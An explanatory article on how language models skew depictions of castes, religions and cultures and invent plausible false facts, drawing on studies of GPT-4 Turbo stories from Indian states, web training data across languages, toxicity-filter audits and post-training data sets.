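# Representational bias and fluent factual error in language models on culture and religion

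## What representational bias and fluent error are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it, and chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use one to write their replies. Representational bias is a systematic skew in the groups a model depicts, how often it depicts them and how it portrays them. Fluent error, usually called hallucination, is a plausible statement in a model's output that is false or has no basis in any source. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, but they often occur together in text about culture and religion. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, found both in one set of machine-written stories about Indian family rituals. Minority groups appeared too rarely, and some characters belonged to castes that the researchers could find no record of.

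### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. After the words "The Hindu festival of lights is", nearly all the probability falls on "Diwali". After a phrase about the harvest rite of one small community, the probability may spread over many names, some real and some that only resemble real ones. The software still picks one, and the resulting sentence is as grammatical and sounds as confident as the one about Diwali.

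The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This procedure doesn't test whether a sentence is true. The model learns facts only as patterns in what people wrote, so it learns a fact well if thousands of pages repeat it but may barely learn one that a single page mentions. Statistical theory links the rate of hallucination to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text.

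After pretraining, a model only continues text. If it is given a question, it may add more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers train the model on example answers, have people or other models rate alternative replies, and then adjust its parameters to make replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. In mathematics or programming, a computer can check whether a result is correct, so the reward can depend on correctness. But a rater who cannot check the name of a funeral rite in Odisha can only judge whether the answer is clear, complete and polite. Post-training can also teach a model to reply "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, but only to the extent that the examples and ratings favour it.

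A language model's fluency is no sign that its claims are true, because the model learns wording and facts from very different amounts of evidence. Every English sentence in the training text helps it learn grammar, and every encyclopedia entry helps it learn encyclopedic style, but perhaps only three sentences concern a given village rite. The model therefore writes fluently long before it is reliable on facts, and it stays fluent on subjects the training text barely covers. Readers have had good reason to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge, since a person who writes easily about canon law has usually studied it, but that inference fails with a language model.

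Many current chatbots can also look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval. This gives the model better text to work from, but the model still generates the answer token by token.

### Representational harms

Software can harm a group by what it hands out or withholds: a job, a promotion, a place on a gig-work platform. Researchers call this allocative harm, and Seth and colleagues note that most earlier work on caste and computing dealt with it. Representational harm lies in the depiction itself. Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, divided it in 2017 into four categories, which Seth and colleagues list as follows:

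- Stereotyping, which means unfairly ascribing attributes to all members of a group.
- Denigration, the use of culturally or historically demeaning terms to belittle a group.
- Non-recognition, a system's failure to recognise or acknowledge that a group exists.
- Under-representation, which limits the visibility of a group and can lead to the systematic erasure of its identity.

A reader can usually point to the sentence that stereotypes or denigrates. Non-recognition and under-representation are harder to see because something is missing, and studies have neglected them as a result. Seth and colleagues report that the few existing papers on caste in language models looked at stereotyping and denigration, while their own work studied non-recognition and under-representation. In OSV News' *AI models overlook religion but also favor some faiths including Catholicism*, a separate group working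 on religion likewise observed that bias studies have tended to look for "the presence of something", such as a stereotype or a slur.

The categories overlap in practice. Some of the stories that Seth and colleagues collected describe a ritual as "tribal" without naming the tribe, so the group appears in the story but in a sense is still unrecognised.

Measuring under-representation also requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. Seth and colleagues used the 2011 Indian census. One could instead compare a model's output with its training text, but developers publish little about that text. A model that exactly reproduced the proportions in a lopsided collection of documents would be unbiased relative to its training text but badly skewed relative to the census. The census seems the better baseline for the question most readers care about, which is whether the people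 in the stories resemble the people in the country.

Seth and colleagues measure a model's default output, the text it produces when the prompt does not say which group or tradition is meant. They grant that anyone who wants a story about a Muslim wedding can ask for one and get it, but argue that minority groups ought to appear without extra effort from the user. The default may matter little to a novelist who knows what to ask for, but it matters more to a pupil who asks for a description of an Indian wedding and does not know what the answer has left out.

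### Four ways an answer can fail

Crawford's categories classify harms to groups. When judging a particular answer, it helps to distinguish four kinds of failure in its text: skewed depiction, invented fact, substitution and omission.

Skewed depiction means showing groups in the wrong proportions. When Seth and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, for stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, its stories favoured Hindu families and the "General castes", the term for people outside the government's categories for disadvantaged groups. No single story is wrong for depicting a Hindu wedding, since many Indian weddings are Hindu. The skew is visible only in counts across many answers to the same request.

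A single answer can reveal an invented fact, such as the caste names mentioned above. The researchers checked each name against central and state government lists, then searched the web for the names they had not found. They counted a name as a hallucination if they found no close match. The test is cautious, but a small community might still be missing from both the lists and the web. It is hard to think of a better test for so many names.

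Substitution means answering a question about one culture with what is true of a more dominant one. Suppose someone asks when Ethiopian Orthodox Christians celebrate Christmas, and a model answers 25 December. That date is right for Catholics and most Protestants, but in Ethiopia the feast usually falls on 7 January. Unlike an invented caste, 25 December appears in many genuine sources as the date of Christmas, so a hasty check will seem to confirm the answer.

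Omission means leaving out a group or a religious perspective where it would be relevant. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reported on studies by a consortium of universities that compared what Americans expected with what models wrote. Depending on the topic, Americans expected religion to come up in 45% to 59% of answers to moral and life questions, but the models mentioned it in 5% to 16%. In an example from The Economist's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, a user who writes that life feels meaningless may be pointed to self-help but not to an imam, priest or rabbi, even though every sentence of the advice could be sound. Whether the gap is a fault depends on whether public expectation is the right standard. Someone who thinks a chatbot should stay secular unless asked could accept all the figures and see no failure.

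Fact-checking will catch most invented names, and it will catch substitution if the checker looks up the right community. It doesn't address skewed depiction or omission, because each statement may pass the check.

### Checkable and disputed questions

Some questions about religion have an answer that anyone can look up. The clearest example is the wording of a verse, since a quotation either matches the text or doesn't. A model that supplies a fluent verse found nowhere in the Bible or the Quran has made a factual error, whatever one's theology. Sometimes the questioner must name an edition before the question has a single answer. For example, the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd" is number 23 in the Hebrew Bible and number 22 in the Vulgate, the old Latin translation.

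Some believers consider an altered verse more serious than an ordinary misquotation. Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at the University of Cambridge quoted by the website Brewminate, raises this point about Islam, which holds that the Quran is the direct and unaltered word of God. He doubts that a model that blends whatever is in its training text can truly communicate Islamic meaning, and he sees a particular problem for anyone trying to learn what is halal (permitted), haram (forbidden), recommended or disliked.

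Authorities within a religion often disagree on such rulings. Of the four main schools of law in Sunni Islam, the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools generally allow Muslims to eat shellfish. The Hanafi school generally allows fish but no other sea animals, and its jurists have argued over whether a prawn is a fish. A model that answers "Yes, shellfish is halal" reports a real ruling but misleads a Hanafi reader. Judaism has a similar disagreement over rice at Passover, which many Sephardi Jews eat and Ashkenazi custom traditionally forbids.

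In such cases the error is to present one view as the only one. The remedy is to attribute each ruling to its school, or to ask which school the reader follows. Attribution also makes a disputed question largely checkable. Readers can check a claim about the Hanafi position on prawns against the school's standard manuals, though they cannot look up whether God permits eating them. Attribution is harder when scholars within a school disagree, and listing every jurist's opinion makes eccentric views seem more accepted than they ever were.

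How a chatbot should treat disagreement is partly its developer's choice, and OpenAI has described its aims in ways that are in some tension. OpenAI writes in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) that its tools should help people "make up their own minds". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the same year that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) includes his remark alongside an anthropologist's warning that drawing on religion to teach AI morals can favour some traditions and distort others. Altman was speaking loosely, and about morals in general, but the idea does not work for religious law. "Permitted" and "forbidden" have no average, and weighting views by how many people hold them only produces the majority's answer.

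### How many people ask

OpenAI analysed how people used ChatGPT for religious matters between September 2025 and September 2026. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) gives the main figures. ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion a week. Each weekly number in the table below is that total multiplied by the religion's share.

| Subject of the request | Share | Requests a week, approximately |
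|---|---|---|
| Islam | 45% | 31.5 million |
| Christianity | 34% | 23.8 million |
| Hinduism | 4% | 2.8 million |
| Judaism | 2% | 1.4 million |
| Buddhism | 1% | 0.7 million |
| Everything else | 14% | 9.8 million |

These are shares of requests, not of believers. Some of the people asking may want to learn about a faith other than their own, according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. Requests about Islam also rise around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and requests about Christianity rise around Easter.

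About 22 million of the weekly requests concern the study of religious texts, and nearly half of the messages about Christianity are about Bible passages. Another 16 million requests a week deal with practices and holidays, and a similar number with beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Many of the answers can therefore be checked against a book, but answers about practice often differ between schools and denominations. OpenAI's researchers wrote that people also ask ChatGPT to find relevant commentaries. This is risky because someone who needs help finding a commentary may not recognise one that does not exist. The researchers added that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth".

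Seventy million is a small share of all ChatGPT use. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* put the mid-2025 total at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or at least 17.5 billion a week. Religion would then make up about 0.4%, and probably less by now, since OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports more than a billion users, up from 700 million a week in July 2025. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* gives a much higher figure, citing a finding by CEFE AI, a research initiative of several faith-based universities, that religious queries made up roughly 5% of a public data set of chatbot conversations. The two figures differ more than tenfold, but they cover different collections of conversations and may well define "religious" differently, so they don't contradict each other.

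The published shares also cover only the five religions named in the table. *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* (Tejeda y Moreno, 2026), a news story for modern Pagans, criticises OpenAI for not specifying how it recognises and counts requests about the practices of minority faiths. This is a gap in the company's statistics, not an error by ChatGPT, but it means outsiders cannot tell from these figures how many people ask the chatbot about small traditions, which its training text probably covers least.

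## How cultures come to be under-represented in training data

Most pretraining text comes from the web, so a tradition starts out under-represented if its members pass it on mainly by speech or write about it in a language with few web pages. Filters then discard some of the collected text. The questions, answers and ratings that developers add for post-training cover yet another mix of subjects.

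### Languages on the web

Google's mC4, a collection of web text in 101 languages, illustrates the imbalance. It contains about 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 0.3 billion of Javanese, a ratio of roughly 9,000 to 1 (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020, *mT5*). *One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022) gives a far lower Javanese figure, 600,000 tokens, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeats it. That figure is almost certainly a misreading of the original table, which lists 0.6 million Javanese pages. The matching figure for Sundanese, 0.3 million tokens, is also a page count.

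Javanese has 84 million speakers, roughly as many as Italian, but mC4 contains about 540 times as many Italian tokens. Aji and colleagues found a similar gap in Wikipedia, which in 2021 had more than 3 GB of Italian articles and less than 50 MB of Javanese ones. Indonesia's schools, government and mass media use Indonesian, and many parents speak it to their children in the hope of better education and jobs. Most of the country's 700 or more languages have no Wikipedia, and people mainly speak them rather than write them.

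The text that does exist can also be skewed toward one religion. The translation resources that Aji and colleagues list for Indonesia's local languages include JW300, which consists of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, and a Javanese and Sundanese test set that uses the Bible. Most speakers of both languages are Muslim. These resources are for machine translation, so they don't show what a chatbot's pretraining text contains, but they suggest how Christian publishing can supply text for languages that have little else in digital form.

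Developers can partly compensate by sampling smaller languages more heavily than their share of the pages. When Xue and colleagues trained their own model on mC4, they sampled each language in proportion to its number of pages raised to the power 0.3. English had about 5,000 times as many pages as Javanese, but the training mix contained only about 13 times as much English (5,000 to the power 0.3). This repeats the same Javanese pages more often but adds no new facts.

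English was the language of 49.5% of websites in September 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys web technology. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists English at 63.6% in January 2022, though a drop this steep may partly reflect which sites the company counts.

A website may have one page or millions, so page counts are more useful than website counts for judging training data. Most developers get at least some of their pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes monthly copies of part of the open web. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, lists languages' shares of the pages in a 2026 crawl. Gujarati, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, was the main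 language of 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, one of the main languages of Ethiopia, of 0.0046%. The report gives no source for most of the speaker estimates behind the total in its title, but the page shares come from Common Crawl's own statistics.

Language-detection software also misses or mislabels text in small languages. The detector that Common Crawl uses covers 160 languages, so it cannot recognise most of Indonesia's. CLD3, the detector behind mC4, does cover Javanese. Aji and colleagues tested it on everyday Javanese, and it identified 83% of the samples in the central dialect, 76% in the western and only 55% in the eastern. Another common detector, fastText, identified 38%, 7% and 10% respectively. These scores are rough, as they are consistent with a test set of only 29 items per dialect. Still, a developer who uses such a tool to sort pages by language will lose or misfile some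 of the Javanese.

Common Crawl has begun asking the public to suggest pages in languages other than English where its crawler can start. Thom Vaughan, one of its engineers, reported that 67 people had submitted more than 4,700 addresses, a small number compared with the billions of pages in a crawl. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) introduced a shared test of language detectors on web text in 109 languages.

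### Places in the text

Language is only a rough measure of culture, because people write about Java in Indonesian, Dutch and English as well as Javanese. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured coverage of places more directly. They sampled CulturaX, a cleaned web corpus derived partly from mC4, and had a language model, Cohere's Command A, label the country or region each document was about.

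In the Portuguese documents with cultural content, 74% of the place labels were Brazil and 11% were Portugal. The United States, Spain and France came next with 1.3% or less each, ahead of Angola and Mozambique, where Portuguese is the official language. The English documents were less concentrated, with 18% about the United States, 8% about India and 4.5% about the United Kingdom.

India was the most frequent place overall, even though the web over-represents Western countries. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, and India has many languages, so their sample is a poor guide to how often India appears in the full corpus. Even with the languages evened out in this way, only one African and one South American location made the top fifty.

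### What quality filters remove

Web text contains spam, duplicates and abuse, so developers filter it before training. Ziems and colleagues describe several methods. In one, developers train a small language model on Wikipedia and discard pages to which it assigns a low probability. The English pages that remain tend to resemble Wikipedia, with standard grammar, a neutral tone and the third person. If a language has only a small Wikipedia, the model has little text to learn from, and the filter may reject good text. Other developers have a language model rate pages against a written definition of quality, or discard any page that contains a word on a blocklist. Earlier research cited by Ziems and colleagues found that filters built on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

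African American Language is a rule-governed variety of English that many, though not all, African Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search for it in 12 mostly English corpora. It made up 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered to keep only educational text, and between 0.007% and 0.18% in the others.

One of these corpora, Google's C4, is available both with and without blocklist filtering, so the blocklist's effect can be measured. By Deas and colleagues' counts, it removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American Language. The blocklist partly worked as intended, since three native speakers who read samples judged the unfiltered texts inappropriate or stereotyped more often than the filtered ones, though they rarely agreed on which texts reinforced a stereotype. Deas and colleagues then ran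 16 model-based filters on equal numbers of texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen were more likely to discard the texts in African American Language.

The texts that remain often poorly reflect how people speak. The readers thought that 51% of the filtered C4 texts in which they recognised features of the variety were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. About 12% of the documents the classifier selected from filtered C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics.

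The exact percentages are doubtful, because the classifier's developers trained it on Twitter posts. In C4, the readers found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts the classifier picked out. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. A passage about Yahweh in Hawai'i Creole also shared features with the variety. The true shares may be lower, unless the classifier missed as many documents as it wrongly included. Many speakers also write in standard English, so losing these documents doesn't remove African American culture in the same proportion.

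### An audit of toxicity filters

Filters for hate speech and sexual content can discard a sentence that mentions a group without insulting it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested this on sentences from about 100,000 English documents in Common Crawl. They ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and replies while a chatbot is in use. Among the filters, Hatebase is a list of slurs, the Shutterstock list contains sexual terms, and Dolma and HateBERT are classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

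The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, by the group or region mentioned. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged fewer than 1% in every row.

| Mention | Hatebase | Shutterstock | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Cisgender people | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
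| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Central America | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Eastern Asia | 3.0 | 82.2 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Southern Asia | 1.8 | 43.4 | 45.2 | 25.8 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Western Europe | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

Stranisci and colleagues computed these rates only within the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The 99.3% for Central America therefore means that the Shutterstock list flagged almost every sentence about Central Americans that any filter flagged, not that it would remove nearly every sentence about them. A rate so close to 100% might also come from many near-copies of one kind of text, such as an advertisement.

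Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Their results support this for the three guardrails but, among the filters, only for the Shutterstock word list. These four flagged mentions of women, transgender people and Central Americans more often than the comparison groups. Hatebase flagged transgender and Central American mentions less often, and Dolma flagged women only slightly more often than men. Non-Western regions were not always flagged more often either, since MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard flagged Southern Asia less than Western Europe. But a single word list can have a large effect, and Google used the Shutterstock list to build C4.

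Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their reasons for keeping text included practical information (76 sentences), political viewpoints (54) and the representation of a group (37), so much of their disagreement with the systems had little to do with culture. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The researchers had chosen extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the percentages don't estimate how much good text the filters remove from a whole corpus.

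Stranisci and colleagues audited only English text and left mentions of religion to future work. It is still unclear whether these filters discard sentences about Muslims or Hindus more often than sentences about Christians.

### What post-training data contain

Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and fewer people produce them. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of ratings for training models to avoid harm. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had more than 13,000 contributors working in 35 languages, but 89% identified as male, and half the material was in English. Developers also generate example answers with other models, as Stanford researchers did with GPT-3.5 for Alpaca. This can pass one model's tendencies on to the next.

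Sahu and colleagues measured how much of this material concerns culture by having Command A label about 5.6 million items. The main data sets compare as follows.

| Data set | Contents | Items labelled | With cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text for pretraining | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Example answers | 1.51 million | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings of answers | 62,000 | 18% |
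| OpenThoughts | Worked reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Prompts written by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68% |
| PRISM | Ratings by a multilingual community | 8,000 | 50% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 2.91 million | 24% |

The "cultural" label covers traditions, values, social behaviour and stereotypes, but also sums in rupees and translation requests. In the pooled data, 95% of translation requests counted as cultural, though many probably contain nothing about anyone's customs.

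Overall, a larger share of prompts has cultural content in UltraFeedback than in Dolci, but the share is smaller in seven of the eleven subject areas. In the humanities, for instance, 36% of UltraFeedback's prompts had cultural content, against 49% of Dolci's. UltraFeedback's overall share is higher because it contains less mathematics, a pattern close to Simpson's paradox. Few mathematics prompts mention culture, and mathematics makes up 42% of the labelled Dolci items but only 4% of UltraFeedback. If every subject in UltraFeedback had Dolci's rate of cultural content, UltraFeedback's overall share would be about 19.6%, slightly above its actual 17.9%.

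### How far the decline can be trusted

Sahu and colleagues conclude that cultural content shrinks from pretraining to post-training, dropping from 65% to 12%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Command A labelled whole documents in CulturaX but only the prompts in the post-training sets. A long web page is much more likely to mention a holiday or a local dish than a one-line question is.

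Sahu and colleagues reason, plausibly, that a prompt with cultural content will get an answer with cultural content, but a neutral prompt can get one too. A request for a wedding speech could count as having no cultural content even if the example answer describes a particular kind of wedding. Such examples may well shape a model's default output.

A rough calculation from their figures by subject suggests that if Dolci kept its own mix of subjects but had CulturaX's rate in each, about 35% of its items would have cultural content. The change of subjects, especially the move to mathematics, would therefore be enough to lower the share from 65% to 35%. The remaining fall, to 12%, happens within subjects, and the difference between documents and prompts could account for much of it. However, Sahu and colleagues left code and tool-use items out of their Dolci sample because these lack cultural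 content, so the share in the complete set is probably below 12%.

Comparisons among the post-training sets are safer, since Command A labelled only the user's side in all of them. Aya reaches 68%, so prompts can have a high share when people from many countries write them. ShareLM, which consists of messages people sent to chatbots, has twice Dolci's share. OpenThoughts is 89% mathematics, so its very low figure hardly depends on the method.

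The labels are noisy. Three people per language labelled a sample of Aya prompts in English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Korean and two forms of written Chinese. Sahu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the culture label, agreement among the human labellers ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement between Command A and the human majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. These scores are for choosing among seven labels, and people may agree more often on whether a text has any cultural content. The human check included no web documents, so it did not test whether Command A labels long pages and short prompts by the same standard.

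The decline is real for mathematics-heavy data, but how large it is from pretraining to post-training is uncertain. The results cover only public data sets, and the post-training data behind the leading chatbots may contain more cultural material or less.

### Adding languages and culture labels

Collecting text in more languages only partly remedies under-representation. When Sahu and colleagues added languages to each data set one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, the number of places covered kept growing, but the share of items with cultural content soon stopped rising. Translation alone does not add places, because a mathematics problem about London is still about London in Swahili. Sahu and colleagues also expect facts about rarely mentioned regions to be doubly hard for a model to learn, because the documents that mention them are often in a rare language.

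Sahu and colleagues then tested whether a model could make better use of the data it already had. They used Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and a version of Dolci with prompts translated into 66 languages. They first trained the finished model further on only the 475,000 items with cultural content. Its score rose by 0.2 percentage points on NormAd, a test of judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable in a given country, but fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and by 5 points in mathematics. They call the results disappointing and note that earlier studies had more success with data collected specifically for culture.

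The second method kept all 3.1 million items and added the labels as text between the prompt and the answer. The researchers left the labels off half of the prompts so that the model would not depend on users to supply them. Compared with training the same base model on the same items without labels, this method raised the NormAd score from 65.4% to 73.4% and the score on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, by 6 points. Mathematics scores did not change, and the BLEnD score fell by 1 point.

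The NormAd gain appeared only when the model answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step first, the version with labels scored 64.7% and the version without them 68.6%. Every figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. The labels seem to have helped the model make quick judgements about social situations, but there is no sign that they gave it more knowledge of everyday life in different countries. Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much cultural data a model needs, or how much of what it learns in pretraining is overwritten in later stages.

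## How a majority in the data becomes nearly the whole of the output

Seth and colleagues argue that GPT-4 Turbo exaggerates imbalances in its training text, so that the most common group in the text takes up nearly all of the output. They call this a winner-take-all dynamic. Their 7,200 stories show a strong skew, but they could not inspect OpenAI's training text, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

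### Stories from four Indian states

Seth and colleagues asked for 500-word stories about births, weddings and deaths in Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh, and worded each request in three ways. The first asked for a story without giving the model access to its earlier ones. The other two included the earlier stories and asked for "another" story or "a different" one. None of the requests told the model to vary religion or caste, because it would have done so. Half of the requests asked for the caste of the main participants, "if and where relevant". The researchers used the 3,600 stories from these requests to measure caste and the other 3,600 to measure religion.

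They identified the religion in the stories by hand, using details such as Vedic chants or a mosque, and set aside the 8% or so in which such details were missing or contradictory. For caste, they used the Indian government's categories. Scheduled Castes are mainly Dalits, whom higher castes once treated as untouchable. Scheduled Tribes are tribal communities outside the caste system, and Other Backward Classes are disadvantaged castes in the middle of the hierarchy. Everyone else belongs to the General castes.

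With the plain request, the General castes were over-represented in birth and death stories from all four states. In death stories, their share exceeded their share of the state's population by 57 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and by 23 in Tamil Nadu, the smallest gap overall. In birth stories, the gap ranged from 34 points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh. Most plain wedding stories also featured General-caste couples, described with many words like "regal" and "grandeur", and every couple was a man and a woman.

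Asking for variety had uneven effects. In birth stories from Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for "another" story pushed the General castes below their share of the population. Asking for "a different" one brought the Rajasthan stories close to the state's real proportions but left the General castes over-represented in Odisha. In Uttar Pradesh, the General castes remained 43 points above their population share in birth stories and 22 points above it in wedding stories, despite requests for variety. GPT-4 Turbo could evidently write about other castes, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why it seldom did so by default.

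The significance tests are less reliable for the requests for variety, because each of those prompts contained the earlier stories. The test assumes that the 100 stories in a series are independent, and these are not. The plain requests don't have this problem, and the gaps there are far too large to be due to chance.

Hindus were over-represented in the plain stories for every state and ritual. In Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh, they remained over-represented under both requests for variety. The gaps in percentage points could not be as large as those for caste, because Hindus made up about 80% of the population of Uttar Pradesh and about 94% of the population of Odisha in 2011. A model that wrote only about Hindus would exceed their share of the population by about 20 points in Uttar Pradesh and 6 in Odisha.

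In Odisha, asking for variety did reduce the Hindu share, mostly in favour of rituals that the stories call "tribal". Part of this change may come from how the researchers classified the stories, because they put tribal rituals under "other" religions. Tribes make up 22% of the state's population and non-Hindus only about 6%, so the census must have recorded most of Odisha's tribal people as Hindu.

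The stories also contained invented names, most often in Odisha.

| State | Invented caste names | Stories with an invented ritual name |
|---|---|---|
| Odisha | 18.2% | 96 |
| Tamil Nadu | 4.9% | 32 |
| Rajasthan | 2.8% | 61 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 2.4% | 26 |

One story describes the funeral customs of the "Dashkumar", a caste the researchers could not trace, in Bijnor, a real district of Uttar Pradesh. They suspect that pressing a model for diversity can produce errors like this, but they report error rates by state, not by type of request, so this can't be confirmed from their figures.

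### Marriages between castes

Couples from different castes were over-represented in the wedding stories for every state and every type of request. Seth and colleagues had expected few such couples, since many Indian families still oppose marriage between castes. The researchers counted only marriages that crossed the lines between General castes, Other Backward Classes and Scheduled Castes.

The researchers suggest that the model may pick the bride's and the groom's castes separately. If group i has a share p_i of the population, the chance that two independent picks differ is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) over all groups. With shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, for example, 64% of couples would be mixed-caste. The researchers calculated this rate for each state from its population, and the model's output roughly matched it.

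This explanation is hard to reconcile with winner-take-all. If 90% of the characters came from the General castes and 5% from each of the other two groups, independent picks would produce mixed couples only 18.5% of the time. For the explanation to hold, the model would have to choose castes much more evenly in wedding stories than it did in stories about births and deaths. It may instead have reproduced a familiar plot in which a couple overcomes their families' objections. "Barriers", "acceptance" and "inter-caste" were among the words that distinguished the more varied wedding stories. Models learn from text, including fiction, where such couples are probably more common than in Indian life.

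### Sampling in proportion or favouring the likeliest answer

Suppose 80% of the wedding stories in a model's training text are about Hindus, 14% about Muslims and 6% about everyone else, roughly the groups' shares of India's population. A model that reproduced these proportions would write about Hindus in about 80 of every 100 stories, while a model that always gave the most likely answer would write about them in all 100. The researchers repeated each request 100 times to tell the two cases apart.

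There are many possibilities between these extremes, and one formula covers them. If p_i is the original share of answer i, its new share is

q_i = p_i^g / (p_1^g + p_2^g + … + p_n^g)

The exponent g controls how strongly the output favours the most likely answer. At g = 1 the shares stay the same, and as g grows the largest share approaches 100%. For g = 2, squaring the three shares gives 0.64, 0.0196 and 0.0036, which are then divided by their sum, 0.6632.

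| Exponent g | Hindu | Muslim | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 91.4% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

Researchers call this sharpening. It raises the ratio between any two shares to the power g. Hindu stories start out 5.7 times as common as Muslim ones, but become 33 times as common at g = 2 and 187 times at g = 3. These exponents are illustrative, and Seth and colleagues did not measure one for GPT-4 Turbo.

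They hypothesize that even a marginal advantage in the training text can lead to the near-total exclusion of other groups. This is a strong claim, because under the formula a moderate exponent can make a large majority almost universal, but a narrow lead needs a far larger one. If three groups start at 40%, 35% and 25%, the leader reaches only 52% at g = 3 and 79% at g = 10. The Hindu majority in these states is large, so the results for religion don't test the claim about marginal advantages.

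Users who reach a model through a programming interface can often adjust the sharpness with a setting called temperature. At each token, a temperature of T has the same effect as an exponent of 1/T, so lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. The Indian stories were generated at the default temperature of 1, at which the software samples each token in proportion to the model's probabilities. Any sharpening must therefore already have been present in the probabilities the model had learned.

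Raising the temperature can undo only part of this sharpening. If training has already applied an exponent of 3, a temperature of 1.5 reduces it to 2, and the Hindu share falls from 99.4% to 96.5%. Much higher temperatures would restore more variety, but they also make unsuitable tokens more likely, until the text stops making sense.

### How ratings can sharpen a model

Post-training is the most likely source of the sharpening. After it, models often produce less varied text concentrated on a few typical answers, which researchers call mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Raters with this typicality bias score a conventional answer higher than an equally good but unusual one.

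To test this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public data set in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a model without post-training assigned to its text. More typical answers tended to receive higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the measuring model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

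The pairs matched on correctness but not necessarily on clarity or organisation. Typical text may also be easier to follow, so part of α may be a reasonable preference for clear writing rather than a bias. A model trained on the ratings would still produce less varied text.

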